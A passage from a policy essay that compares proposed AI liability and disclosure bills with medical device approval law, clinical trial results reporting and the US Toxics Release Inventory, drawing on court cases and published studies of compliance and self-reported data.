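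The makers of the riskiest medical devices have much stronger legal protection, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, but they have to do more to get it. The device needs full premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the Court noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application. After approval, the manufacturer needs permission to make changes that affect safety, and it must report deaths and serious injuries. Patients can still sue if the company violated the federal requirements and state law imposes the same duty.

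Most devices reach the market by a shorter route, with the manufacturer showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That review took an average of 20 hours. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let patients sue over such a device, partly because the agency had checked whether it was equivalent, not whether it was safe. SB 3444's exception for models similar to an earlier one resembled this shorter route, but it gave developers full legal protection and let them judge the similarity themselves.

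A company can also keep its legal protection after lying to the regulator. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that injured patients could not sue under state law over false statements made to the FDA to get a device onto the market, because policing that fraud was the agency's job. This rule is tolerable if the agency has the staff and the will to police fraud.

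Even thorough review lets some dangerous devices through. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA considered the most serious. Of these, 21 involved devices that had gone through full approval, and 80 involved devices that had taken the shorter route. Far more devices take the shorter route, so these counts don't prove that full approval works better. They also don't show whether manufacturers became less careful after 2008, when *Riegel* confirmed their protection.

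None of the AI bills offers this bargain. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would be the closest equivalent to the FDA's reviewers, but a good assessment would not protect the developer from lawsuits by the families. AI companies also change their products much more often than heart valve makers do, so requiring permission for every significant change would burden them far more.

### Clinical trial results

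Drug companies used to choose which trials to publish, and the published results for antidepressants looked better than the results in the FDA's files. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 trials with what medical journals published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective.

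A 2007 federal law requires sponsors of many clinical trials to register them publicly and post the results, generally within a year of completion. The penalty can exceed $10,000 a day. The law offers no protection from lawsuits, so it resembles California's SB 53 more than SB 3444.

At first, few sponsors met their legal duty to post clinical trial results. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015) examined 13,327 trials that had ended by August 2012 and were probably covered, and found that sponsors had posted results within a year for 13 percent. New regulations clarified the duty in 2017. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) then checked 4,209 trials and found that sponsors had reported results for 64 percent, and on time for 41 percent. The government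 had apparently not fined anyone by then, so sponsors could ignore the large fines the law allowed.

Researchers could calculate these figures because the register lists trials before their results are due. Registration also exposes sponsors and scientists who change a trial's question after seeing the results. In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their original plans and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to justify a letter to the journal.

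AI developers have no such register, so outsiders can't count the tests that a company leaves out. The medical figures may therefore overstate how much unwatched developers would disclose. But there are far fewer frontier developers than trial sponsors, and each attracts far more attention, so people would notice a completely missing report within days.

### Reported and measured pollution

Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release each year. Congress created this system, the Toxics Release Inventory, in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A factory can estimate its releases instead of measuring them. The factory gets no legal protection for reporting, and the inventory doesn't limit how much it may release.

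*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) reports that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the first emissions data came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industry. This is some of the best evidence that disclosure alone can change behavior, although it relies on the companies' own emissions figures.

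*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared those figures with measurements from Environmental Protection Agency monitors, which did not always show declines as large as the ones factories reported. The paper also checked the first digits of the reported numbers. In many natural sets of data, about 30 percent of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid didn't fit this pattern, which suggests that some factories were not estimating their emissions carefully but doesn't prove that they were lying.

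Part of the apparent improvement came from factories that no longer had to report. A factory that uses less than a set amount of a chemical is exempt, so its remaining emissions are left out of the total. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could explain up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. AI laws have thresholds too, and a developer that kept a model's training just under 10^26 operations would not have to report on it, even if the model was dangerous.

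The inventory resembles AI reporting in the way that matters most for accuracy, because the company produces the number and hardly anyone checks it. In Gujarat, too, the gap between reported and actual pollution emerged only when somebody else took measurements. But pollution is easier to compare and check, because a pound of lead is the same in every factory and air can be monitored without the owner's permission. A government tester has to ask the developer for access to examine a model before its release, or a version that never leaves the company.
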